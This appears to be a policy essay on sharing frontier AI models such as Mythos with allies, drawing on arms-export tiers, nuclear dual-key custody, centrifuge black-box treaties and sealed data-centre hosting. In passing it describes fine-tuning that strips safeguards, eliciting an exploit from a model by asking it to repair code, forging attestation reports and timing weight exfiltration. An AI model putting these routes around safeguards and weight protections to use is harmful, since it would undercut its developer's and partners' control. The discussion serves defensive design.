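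Much of this remains in *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, part of the current manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages government-to-government arms sales. Officials decide case by case, and they need a clearly defined benefit to the United States and an agreement with the recipient on protecting secrets. They must also avoid "false impressions", so until someone with authority has approved a secret's release, they may not suggest that it will be available. No such rule applied to Anthropic's short-lived offer of Mythos to the European Union.

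Deciding case by case is slow. The 1992 directive allows a committee ten full working days to consider one exception, after several other offices have given their views. That delay is tolerable for a missile that will be in service for thirty years, but less so for a model that its developer may replace within months. In actual or imminent hostilities, the directive lets a senior US commander release information up to Top Secret to a participating allied force and report it afterwards. A supplier could likewise unlock a function for an ally whose hospitals were under attack and review the decision later.

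### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted a faster way to share military technology under AUKUS, their security partnership. American arms exports normally require a State Department licence, but since September 2024 an exemption has let approved companies and public bodies in the three countries exchange many military goods, services and technical data without one. Transfers must stay within the three countries, and recipients in Australia or Britain must be authorised users, vetted with the involvement of their own government. The exemption doesn't cover items on a list of excluded technologies, which includes much missile technology. Congress required the administration to certify, before the exemption could start, that both partners had export controls comparable to America's.

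The exemption depends on the country, organisation and technology involved, and each criterion addresses risks that the others miss. An Australian shipyard must be authorised to qualify, and even then it needs a licence for an excluded item. However, officials exclude the most sensitive technologies, so the exemption helps least with the transfers that partners find hardest to arrange.

### Eighteen favoured allies

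The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, relied much more heavily on countries. It controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of some models. A model came under control if its developer had kept the weights private and had used more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. If 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach that total in

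10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days.

The rule put countries into three tiers. Companies headquartered in any of eighteen favoured allies, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if they met security conditions. Most countries were in the middle tier, which required licences for weights and set quotas on chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused licences.

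The number of training operations is a weak guide to a model's danger. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the relation between this number and ability changes as algorithms become more efficient. They would use tests for dangerous abilities to decide which models belong in the top tier. The country list had a similar weakness. The rule set security conditions, but whether meeting them was enough depended on where a company had its headquarters. A well-guarded data centre owned by a Swiss company started from a worse position than one owned by a Spanish company.

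The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. As a result, nobody knows whether the tiers would have made any model weights safer.

### Companies choose organisations and functions

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, through Project Glasswing. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that the partners were mainly American and that the US and UK governments also received access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them working in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

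Anthropic chose partners based on how much harm an attack on their code could cause. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much a partner needs the model, not how reliable the partner is, so new partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access. The announcement doesn't explain those requirements, so a refused applicant would find it hard to know what to improve. Security matters because the original 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and details of any still unrepaired would be valuable to a thief.

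Information Age reports that the new members came from countries including France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and India, and it also lists NATO and ENISA. Switzerland and India had both been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. South Korea had been among the eighteen favoured allies, yet the White House wanted Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom. If the White House was right about SK Telecom, sorting by country would have led to the wrong decision in all three cases.

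Selecting organisations one at a time is too slow to meet the expected demand. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the strongest cyber tools. At 150 new organisations every two months, admitting 100,000 would take more than a century. The company therefore also plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations access to Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks.

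OpenAI already had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026. It verifies cybersecurity researchers' identities and then gives them more permissive models (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). In May, OpenAI offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders. The European Commission welcomed the offer and said its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" (Tech Brew, *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*).

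The June directive briefly made nationality the deciding factor again. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian a few days later, allied delegates raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting "trusted partners". They argued that better models would help G7 countries defend themselves against China and other rivals, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. A diplomatic source told Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) that the partners could be either countries or companies, so the delegates had not settled which of the two they were sorting.

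It did not lead to a public scheme. Lutnick's June list included only American organisations, and after he lifted the controls there was no ban to exempt anyone from.

### Rating the kinds of access

A supplier sorting model functions into tiers needs some idea of which ones are dangerous. Hurel and colleagues at RUSI drew up an Access–Risk Matrix for outside evaluators who test closed models. It rates how much each kind of access, such as asking the model questions, reading its internal workings, changing them, or seeing its training data, contributes to each risk, such as theft of the model, tampering, jailbreaks or stolen passwords. The rating is "high" if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, "medium" if it helps meaningfully, and "low" if its contribution is indirect or limited.

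Asking a model questions rates as high risk only for jailbreaks, and as medium risk for theft because of distillation. Reading the model's internals rates as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Changing them rates as high risk for tampering, jailbreaks, use as a weapon, and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall.

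Google, which supported the work, sells frontier models and so has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The ranking of risks would suit a developer that wanted to limit evaluators' access, although the RUSI researchers argue for making evaluation easier. Their ratings draw on published research and discussions with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and they call the ratings only indicative. They also excluded government regulators and law enforcement, so an allied ministry cannot simply look up its own rating.

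A larger problem for allies is that the matrix rates how deeply someone can reach into a model, not what the model will do for them. Asking Mythos 5 for a working attack on a power grid counts only as querying the model, which is among the safest kinds of access in the matrix. A supplier has to consider both the depth of access and the functions the model will perform.

Toh and Jain come closer to this by rating a model on its ability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, and regulators instead of developers would run the system. But their scheme puts a whole model into one tier, whereas Anthropic offers the same weights to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted defenders as Mythos 5.

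### Nine decisions

Suppose a national cyber agency, a hospital software company and a university, all in a close ally, apply to use a model like Mythos 5 remotely. Each asks to use it to find bugs and write exploits (working attacks that use those bugs), and to fine-tune it (train the finished model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights). A sensible supplier might decide as follows.

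| Applicant | Finding bugs | Writing exploits | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | Yes, in systems it has authority to test | Yes, by named staff on an isolated network | Case by case, on a separate copy that the developer hosts and retests |
| Hospital software vendor | Yes, in its own code | No; the agency confirms the worst flaws | No; it can include its code in its requests |
| University | Yes, in open-source software, if it tells the maintainers before publishing | Only against practice targets | Yes, for a time-limited study of safeguards on a separate hosted copy |

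Requests to find bugs are the easiest to grant, because finding bugs mostly helps people repair software. The conditions depend on whose software it is. The agency is responsible for government systems, and the vendor can fix its own product. The university has to rely on others to make repairs and should give them time to do so.

The agency needs exploits to learn which of several hundred flaws an attacker could use and to check that a repair works. The vendor can usually repair a flaw without an exploit, and a stolen exploit would work against every hospital that had not yet installed the repair. Refusing the vendor exploits has a drawback, because engineers sometimes dismiss a flaw until they see someone exploit it, but the agency can demonstrate the exploit in those cases. The university can study how models write attacks on deliberately flawed software that no hospital or bank runs.

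Fine-tuning calls for more caution because it can remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The agency may still have a good reason to request fine-tuning, such as working with old government software in an unusual programming language, so the developer should test the altered copy before anyone uses it. The vendor gains too little to justify the risk. The university needs fine-tuning because its research tests whether safeguards survive it, and the developer can keep its separate screening programs running and delete the copy at the end.

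The university is allowed to fine-tune and the vendor is not, even though the vendor may well have better security, so this table could not be based on a single ranking of the applicants by trustworthiness.

If all three organisations were in a friendly country that has no security agreement with the supplier state, the agency should lose exploit-writing and fine-tuning, because only its government's promises would prevent misuse. The other seven decisions can stand. American hospitals might run the vendor's software, and they are safer if the vendor finds the bugs in it, wherever the vendor is based.

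The riskiest permission in the table lets the agency write exploits. The Australian Signals Directorate, which welcomed its country's admission to Glasswing, defends Australian networks and conducts offensive operations abroad. Admitting such an organisation as a whole would give both jobs the same access, so the supplier should admit a particular team for a particular task.

Finding bugs and writing exploits are also harder to separate than the table's separate columns make them look. Amazon's researchers obtained an exploit from Fable 5 by asking it to read and repair code. A week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general access to Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A supplier should therefore vet anyone permitted to find bugs on the assumption that they will also be able to get some exploits.

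### Resentment, nationality and bargaining

Countries in the middle tier have reason to be offended. The Diffusion Rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and left out the other seventeen, including Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on defence. The Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule partly because giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have harmed relations with them.

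The older systems caused less offence partly because their rankings were hidden. Britain and the United States kept UKUSA itself secret, and the United States does not publish the levels its National Disclosure Policy permits for each country. But this secrecy leaves allies unable to plan. A supplier state could instead publish its tests and tell each government its own result in private. It also helps if countries can move up, as Australia did when it joined UKUSA in 1956 after a decade in the agreement's in-between category.

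Sorting by organisation instead of country would remove some of the resentment, and nationality is a poor measure of security. But vetted organisations leak too. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, a case that Hurel and colleagues classify as accidental exposure. Unlike a company, a country can grant security clearances, prosecute a leaker and sign an agreement that binds its agencies. Nationality therefore affects whether anyone can enforce the terms of access. Enforcement matters most for exploits and weights, and hardly at all for a vendor searching its own code.

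Bargaining is harder to prevent, because people who want to be on a list have a reason to offer something to whoever can change it. Lutnick's power to alter his list would have allowed him to ask for almost anything in return for a place on it. Tech Brew suggests that OpenAI's offer to Europe was as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy. Europe can bargain too, since its AI Act lets it demand access to the riskiest models and fine developers up to 3% of their global revenue if they refuse.

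Some bargaining over access is legitimate. The National Disclosure Policy openly requires a benefit at least equal to the value of the secret, and an ally can provide a relevant benefit by contributing safety tests or reports of attacks. Lowering a tariff to keep access does not make the model safer in the ally's hands, and the ally can expect another demand later. Recording the reasons for decisions would make it easier to distinguish these cases. The Department of Defense requires officials who refuse a release to summarise the analysis behind the refusal in writing. An ally that received this summary would know whether the refusal was due to a security problem it could fix, such as weak servers, or to a trade dispute.

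## How nuclear technology was lent to allies without its secrets

Tiers set who may receive a capability and for what purpose, but they do not physically stop a recipient from doing more with it. Nuclear suppliers have worked on that problem since the 1950s. They have lent allies bombs and uranium centrifuges, and agreed to supply submarine reactors, while trying to keep the ally from using the equipment alone, copying it or learning how it works. These arrangements became harder to maintain when a weapon had to be ready at short notice, and when someone the supplier did not control needed to know what was inside the equipment.

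### Two keys for one missile

In February 1958 the United States and Britain agreed to station Thor missiles in England. The 60 missiles had a range of 1,500 miles, and each carried a 1.44-megaton warhead, almost a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Britain owned and manned the missiles, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1983). According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the McMahon Act, the US law on atomic energy, kept the warheads under American control.

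*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the British and American governments shared control. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two officers received orders through separate chains of command, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its order.

Under the original plan, the Americans would have held a key and also kept the warheads in separate stores until a crisis. Making a missile ready would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the planners chose to fit the warheads permanently. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, had been warned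 that America's "exclusive custody" would then amount to holding one of two firing keys, and that Britain, which held the other, could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

The dual-key system was imperfect, and it protected Britain as the host better than it protected the United States as the supplier. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer had to correct the fault in every missile. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the system was "a game we all played", apparently to find its weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think a British crew might have been able to arm its missiles without permission. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in a launch.

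### Who really held the bombs

In late 1960, members of the US Congress toured nuclear bases in Europe to see whether American custody of the weapons was real. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had technical custody but "very little real custody on our part", and that for practical purposes it had handed the weapons over to its allies. The committee was especially worried about allied aircraft standing on runways with American bombs aboard. At one airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

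Holifield feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebel officers would seize the weapons. Congress as a whole still believed that the United States alone possessed the weapons, as the law required. Holifield called this sole possession a fiction in some cases, and wanted the government to change the law if it could not comply.

The committee had pressed for stricter custody before the trip, so it was not a neutral inspector. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, did not dispute Holifield's account. By then another inspection had found great improvement, including better selection and training of the American guards. Some of the weakness had been in staffing, which the United States could fix without new technology.

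### What a coded lock can do

One of the committee's consultants, the physicist Harold Agnew, had suggested an electronic device that would let Americans keep master control of a weapon on an allied base. It became the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy was worried enough to halt the spread of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

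Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims in order of difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of US control, and the third was to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

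Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by military units, since neither would have the code or much time. But he thought no lock could fully protect a weapon seized by a government unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The early locks could only delay such a government. Later designs disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with the lock.

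Even a perfect lock prevents only detonation, so a thief could still study a bomb's design or remove its plutonium. This is one reason American custodial troops stayed with the weapons after the locks arrived. The law still required American possession, and somebody had to notice a theft, report it and if necessary destroy the weapon. The guards could also hold the codes. Wiesner pointed out that headquarters could release the code to the American officer with the unit, which would make the weapon as ready for use as it had been before the lock was fitted. The United States could therefore trade control for speed during a crisis without altering the equipment.

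Lemnitzer worried about the opposite failure, that an attack might destroy a headquarters or its communications and leave soldiers with weapons they could not unlock. His fear was reasonable, since the congressional visitors had found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris. An ally that depends on a code from abroad has the same worry and less say over who sends the code.

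Holifield's committee wanted locks only on weapons that foreigners might reach, and objected to putting them on bombs in purely American hands, but Kennedy ordered locks on both. Advisers in Washington had argued for uniform treatment, and locking only the allies' weapons would have shown which soldiers the United States distrusted. Using the same locks did not give the allies equal control. Italy's government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, and a code held by Americans could not provide one. Where an ally flew the aircraft or launched the missile, it could still refuse to do so. A partner with remote access to a frontier model can likewise refuse to use it, but has no technical means to stop the supplier from using the same model in ways the partner opposes.

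### Centrifuges as classified documents

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, with more passes, material for bombs. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together through a consortium called Urenco. Bannink, of the Dutch documentation centre Laka, writes that until then, enrichment had been primarily an American and Soviet monopoly.

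When Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States, the three governments released the technology in stages. An agreement printed in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1990), let Urenco transfer only the secrets it might need to obtain American licences. The 1992 Treaty of Washington, whose text appears in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), covered construction and operation. The treaty's definition of classified information includes information "incorporated in centrifuge equipment and components". A centrifuge is therefore legally classified, like its blueprints, and a person without clearance may not look inside it.

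The American authorities still needed enough information to judge whether the plant was safe. A 2011 agreement for further plants, the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), obliges the European side to provide the information that US regulators need to protect the secrets under American law. Secrets normally go first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must guard them at least as well as the Europeans do. The United States may send the technology back only to the country or group of partners it came from. A supplier of sealed AI models would face a similar difficulty if the partner's regulator wanted to examine them, and could give a few cleared officials access without extending it to the customer.

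American secrecy law could also have prevented Urenco and its governments from seeing how their own technology was performing at the New Mexico plant. The law treats much of the data produced at an enrichment plant as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secret, even when the machines are European. The Treaty of Washington therefore gives Urenco and its governments a right of access to such data from the plant.

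France joined through a different arrangement, because its nuclear company Areva competed with Urenco. Areva bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes the centrifuges for both firms (Areva, 2006). The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Government, 2007), the governing treaty signed in Cardiff in 2005, bars ETC's shareholders from using their ownership to see classified information. Areva could therefore own half of ETC and operate its centrifuges without any right to learn how they worked. The European Commission added commercial restrictions, and Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* describes a commitment that the two firms would not exchange sensitive information about their enrichment operations through ETC.

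The Treaty of Cardiff contains no clause on physical seals or maintenance. The black box instead depends on secrecy law, on ETC being the only manufacturer, and on how the centrifuges are built. A centrifuge spins inside a closed vacuum casing for many years without maintenance, and operators can leave a failed one in place, so they rarely have a practical reason to open the casing. ETC's specialists handle the work that requires knowledge of the design.

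In return, the treaty entitles both Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and forbids ETC to discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. A committee with one representative from each government must decide unanimously on any transfer outside those countries. The treaty runs for an initial 30 years, and its duties on peaceful use, inspection and secrecy continue after a withdrawal until the governments replace them. In June 2026, no allied user of a frontier model had such an entitlement to supply.

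Inspectors can also check a plant without opening the centrifuges or learning their design. They can look for suspicious pipework between the machines and measure the uranium that passes through. Urenco (2017) names the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, as its inspectors. France already had nuclear weapons, but it promised not to make weapons-grade uranium with ETC's machines and accepted permanent IAEA safeguards on any plant that used them.

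Even if a supplier seals its machines against the customer and knows what leaves the plant, the two sides still have to agree on which uses are "peaceful." The US Department of Energy took a position on how the treaties affected the production of tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2014) found the legal basis for this position difficult to assess without further documents, some of which might have to remain confidential.

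### The theft that no customer committed

Urenco's major security failure occurred in its own supply chain, before either black-box treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch laboratory subcontracted to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping to translate German centrifuge documents. The laboratory moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975, after he came under suspicion, but by then he had seen the designs. He left for Pakistan that December with copied drawings and knowledge of which firms sold the parts.

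Pakistan produced weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later passed centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had read the centrifuge documents as a translator, so sealing the machines against customers would not have prevented the leak.

The case also shows how much work remains after someone steals nuclear designs. Khan had drawings, experience and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan's government was willing to spend heavily, but the country still needed years to build and run a plant. That gave Western governments time to respond, which they failed to use well.

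### Reactors behind a weld

The AUKUS partners signed their agreement on naval reactors on 5 August 2024 (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, 2024). The agreement took effect on 17 January 2025 and permits the transfer of reactors and nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). The fuel will reach Australia inside "complete, welded power units" (quoted by AFP, carried by SpaceWar).

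The weld seals in highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a bomb. The reactor core should last as long as the submarine, about 33 years for the American Virginia class, so Australia never has to open the unit to refuel it. Removing the fuel would be very difficult and would disable the submarine. This matters to other countries too, because inspectors can't routinely check nuclear fuel in a submarine at sea.

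Knowledge is harder to seal off than hardware. In 1962 Holifield discussed giving another country a complete nuclear submarine without revealing its internal design. Experts had advised that a crew would need to know the design to operate the submarine or deal with an accident. The AUKUS agreement provides for this. According to Hogan Lovells' *AUKUS new agreement signed to enable transfer of nuclear materials*, it continues an exchange of propulsion secrets that began under a 2021 agreement and adds the transfer of the propulsion plants themselves. Australia will therefore learn a good deal about how to run a reactor. But it is not allowed to use that knowledge to become independent, because the terms described in Australian Defence Magazine's *New AUKUS agreement signed* forbid it to enrich or reprocess naval fuel or to buy any from a fourth country.

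Australia also carries much of the risk, although it may not open the unit it receives. It must compensate its partners for any liability from nuclear risks connected with the material they send, and must store and dispose of the spent fuel and other waste. The agreement runs until 2075, but any party can leave with a year's notice. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, reports that the Australian government dismissed criticism of the liability and termination clauses by calling them standard.

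One year's notice is short compared with a submarine's working life. A supplier that left could withhold new submarines, spare parts and training. However, it could not switch off a reactor at sea, and Australia would have far more time to adjust than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June. None of this has been tested in practice, because no reactor has been delivered yet.

### Conditions for black-box supply

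The three cases relied on four conditions to different degrees, and weights meet few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear equipment | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| A physical seal | Lock, closed casing or weld | None, unless the supplier adds one |
| Upkeep by the supplier | Specialists, spare parts and replacements | Little, because weights do not wear out |
| Slow copying | Years of work with factories and scarce materials | Minutes, with ordinary storage |
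| Few sites | Bases, plants and submarines that people can guard and count | Possible, but nobody can count hidden copies |

Slow copying matters most, because it makes an imperfect seal useful. If a government breaks into a bomb or steals a centrifuge drawing, it still has years of work ahead, and the supplier can use them to block purchases, apply pressure or strengthen its defences. Weights give no such warning. The 2.8 terabytes of a model as large as Kimi K3 contain 2.24 × 10^13 bits, which a connection carrying 10^10 bits a second could transmit in

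2.24 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 2,240 seconds

or about 37 minutes. The copy would be perfect. The thief would need computers to run it, but 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold all the weights, and companies already sell such chips. A seal on weights therefore has to prevent theft altogether, whereas a seal on a centrifuge can be worthwhile if it only delays it.

Copying a model's weights is also harder to notice than the theft of a bomb or a submarine's reactor, because the original stays in place. Secret documents can be copied in the same way. The Treaty of Cardiff requires an annual count of its most secret documents, but such a count would not have caught Khan, who could take copies and leave the originals. His theft of centrifuge designs is therefore a closer precedent for the theft of weights than the seizure of a bomb would be.

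Upkeep gives an AI developer some influence, though less than ETC has. A partner with a copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely without spare parts, but will want the next version. A stolen model becomes outdated faster than Khan's 1970s centrifuge designs, which were still useful to Iran decades later. But it remains dangerous until the software flaws it can find are fixed, and hospitals and power companies can be slow to fix them.

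The easiest of the four conditions for a supplier to arrange is having few sites. It can restrict an ally to one or two guarded data centres, and can try to supply the missing seal with encryption and specialised chips. It would be unwise to remove the guards even then, since the United States kept soldiers beside its locked bombs, which are much harder to copy than a model.

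## Running a model in a partner's data centre without giving away the weights

Model weights can't be physically sealed, so a supplier that places a model in an allied country has to protect them with encryption, specialised chips and limits on outgoing data. Companies already sell similar systems. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on equipment that customers install in their own data centres and can keep disconnected from the internet. A government is harder to guard against than a bank because it controls the police, the power supply and the laws that apply to the data centre.

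### Why a partner wants the model at home

Secrecy is the strongest reason to run a local copy. An agency can search software for flaws without sending the software or the list of flaws it finds out of the country.

The delay in reaching a model hosted overseas matters little for most uses. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a request from Canberra to a server near Washington, some 16,000 kilometres away, needs at least 160 milliseconds for the round trip. Users are unlikely to notice that when an answer takes several seconds to write. An AI agent that made 1,000 round trips at that speed would lose less than three minutes, which could matter to a team trying to block an attack in progress but to few other users.

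A local copy also keeps working when an undersea cable breaks. It may stop working after a political quarrel, because in a sealed system the supplier normally has to release a key each time a server starts. A supplier that wanted to end the arrangement could withhold the key at the next restart. Keys that last longer make the partner's access more secure but reduce the supplier's control.

The supplier's main worry is that a third party might gain access to the data centre. In 2024 Microsoft was planning to work with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. The US House China Select Committee warned that both friends and adversaries wanted model weights and advanced chips. It was more worried about China gaining access through the UAE than about the UAE itself. The committee asked the National Intelligence Council, which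 prepares assessments for the US government, to examine the deal before officials let it proceed.

### From an encrypted disk to a working model

Sealed hosting works in five steps:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and ships them. Without the key, the partner has a few terabytes of meaningless numbers.
2. When a server starts, its chip measures each piece of software before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
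3. The chip lists the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The report includes a random number that the supplier has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. This procedure is called remote attestation.
4. The supplier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved configurations. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, locked so that only the protected part of that machine can open it.
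5. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the data centre's administrators cannot read. Questions arrive encrypted, and answers leave the same way.

If a technician adds a small program that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes. The supplier sees a configuration it has not approved and does not send the key.

The partner can use the same report to check whether the software sends the partner's questions back to the supplier. A fingerprint is only useful for this if the partner, or someone it trusts, has examined the software that produced it.

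Attestation proves which software is running, but an approved program could still have a flaw that lets the weights out. If the hosted model is as good as Mythos at finding flaws, the partner could ask it to look for one in the software that protects the weights, and the supplier would not see those questions. The supplier would be wise to run the same search first, with the strongest model it has.

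### The host owns the building

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was using them, and that promising methods were at least a year away. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters story, reports that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions. Protected memory is now much more common, but ordinary chips still have to decrypt the weights to do arithmetic with them, so a readable copy exists inside the machine.

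The designers of these protections mainly wanted to stop software attacks by a dishonest administrator or another customer on the same machine. In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections on widely used processors. TEE.fail, published that October, also showed that an attacker could forge attestation reports. Chipmakers generally do not promise to stop an attacker who can handle the hardware.

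A forged report is especially damaging to sealed hosting, because the supplier responds to it by sending the key. Compromising one server is enough to expose the weights, since every server holds the same ones. A host state can also practise the attack for as long as it likes on chips of the same type that it bought elsewhere.

Cloud companies have the same physical access to their customers' secrets as a partner government hosting a model would have to its weights, but a company caught opening its servers to get at those secrets would lose its business. A partner government caught doing this would lose its ally's trust, which may deter it less if it thinks the ally will need its airbases anyway.

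The supplier can add locked cages, cameras, its own guards, and sensors that erase the keys when someone opens a server. The host can order the guards out, but that would warn the supplier, which could then stop releasing keys. These measures should deter a government that values the alliance, but they do less against a spy on the data centre's staff, who needs to make only one copy undetected.

### What hardware can guarantee so far

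"Hardware-enabled guarantees" are features of chips, or of devices attached to chips, that let an outsider check or limit what the chips do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed such methods and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They considered how states that may be determined to cheat could check each other's use of thousands of chips, which is a harder problem than sharing among allies.

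Three technical approaches could help check what an operator's chips are doing. Chips can record and report their own activity, as in remote attestation. Devices called network taps can intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the operator's account of their work. Sensors can measure power use and show whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips may need replacing. Some taps and sensors could be fitted to chips already in use.

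Baker and colleagues conclude that all three will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They say the remaining work includes openly published and heavily tested designs for secure start-up and protected memory, as well as tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They wrote this in July 2025, and the physical attacks published later that year support their caution.

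Allies have an easier task than rivals in one respect, because they can agree on a device, such as a network tap, that both have inspected. The partner can check that the tap does not copy its questions, and the supplier can check that it would detect weights leaving the data centre. Baker and colleagues also warn that some checking mechanisms can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A partner should ask about this early, since a chip that sends reports to a foreign supplier may also shut down on a foreign order.

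Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the reply. Since a signal in fibre covers 200 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot make it faster than light in glass allows, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built a check of this kind as optional software.

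The location check is too coarse to tell one building from another, or often one small country from its neighbour. It also relies on the secret key inside the chip. If a thief extracts that key, a cheap computer in the permitted city can answer while the real chip works elsewhere. A chip that never moves can still serve a forbidden customer over the network, so the location check cannot replace checks on who is using the chip.

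### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. If the data centre can send out only one megabit (10^6 bits) a second, a thief needs

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds

or about 93 days, even if the stolen data uses the whole connection. At ten megabits a second, the theft takes about nine days.

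Written answers are tiny by comparison. A token of English text is about four characters long, or 32 bits, so one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second for each person, that is enough for more than 600 people at once. This limit would be too low for a data centre serving a whole country, but a national cyber agency could work within it, though it would need another route for large files, images and video.

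In May 2025, Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold its model weights. In a partner's data centre, the device that enforces such a limit needs as much protection as the servers, because a technician could bypass it by moving a cable. The limit also does not prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

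The 93-day estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because a thief can round each weight to half a byte. This makes the model slightly worse but halves the time to about 46 days. A larger model would take longer, about 259 days for one as big as Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

This calculation does not account for the fact that, in sealed hosting, the supplier has already shipped the encrypted weights to the partner, who needs only the key to read them. A key is typically 256 bits long and would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. Limiting outgoing data therefore gives hardly any protection against the host, though it works well against a distant thief who doesn't have the encrypted file. The supplier should keep the key in a part of the machine that the software generating the answers cannot reach, and should guard the encrypted disks as if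 they were unencrypted.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers
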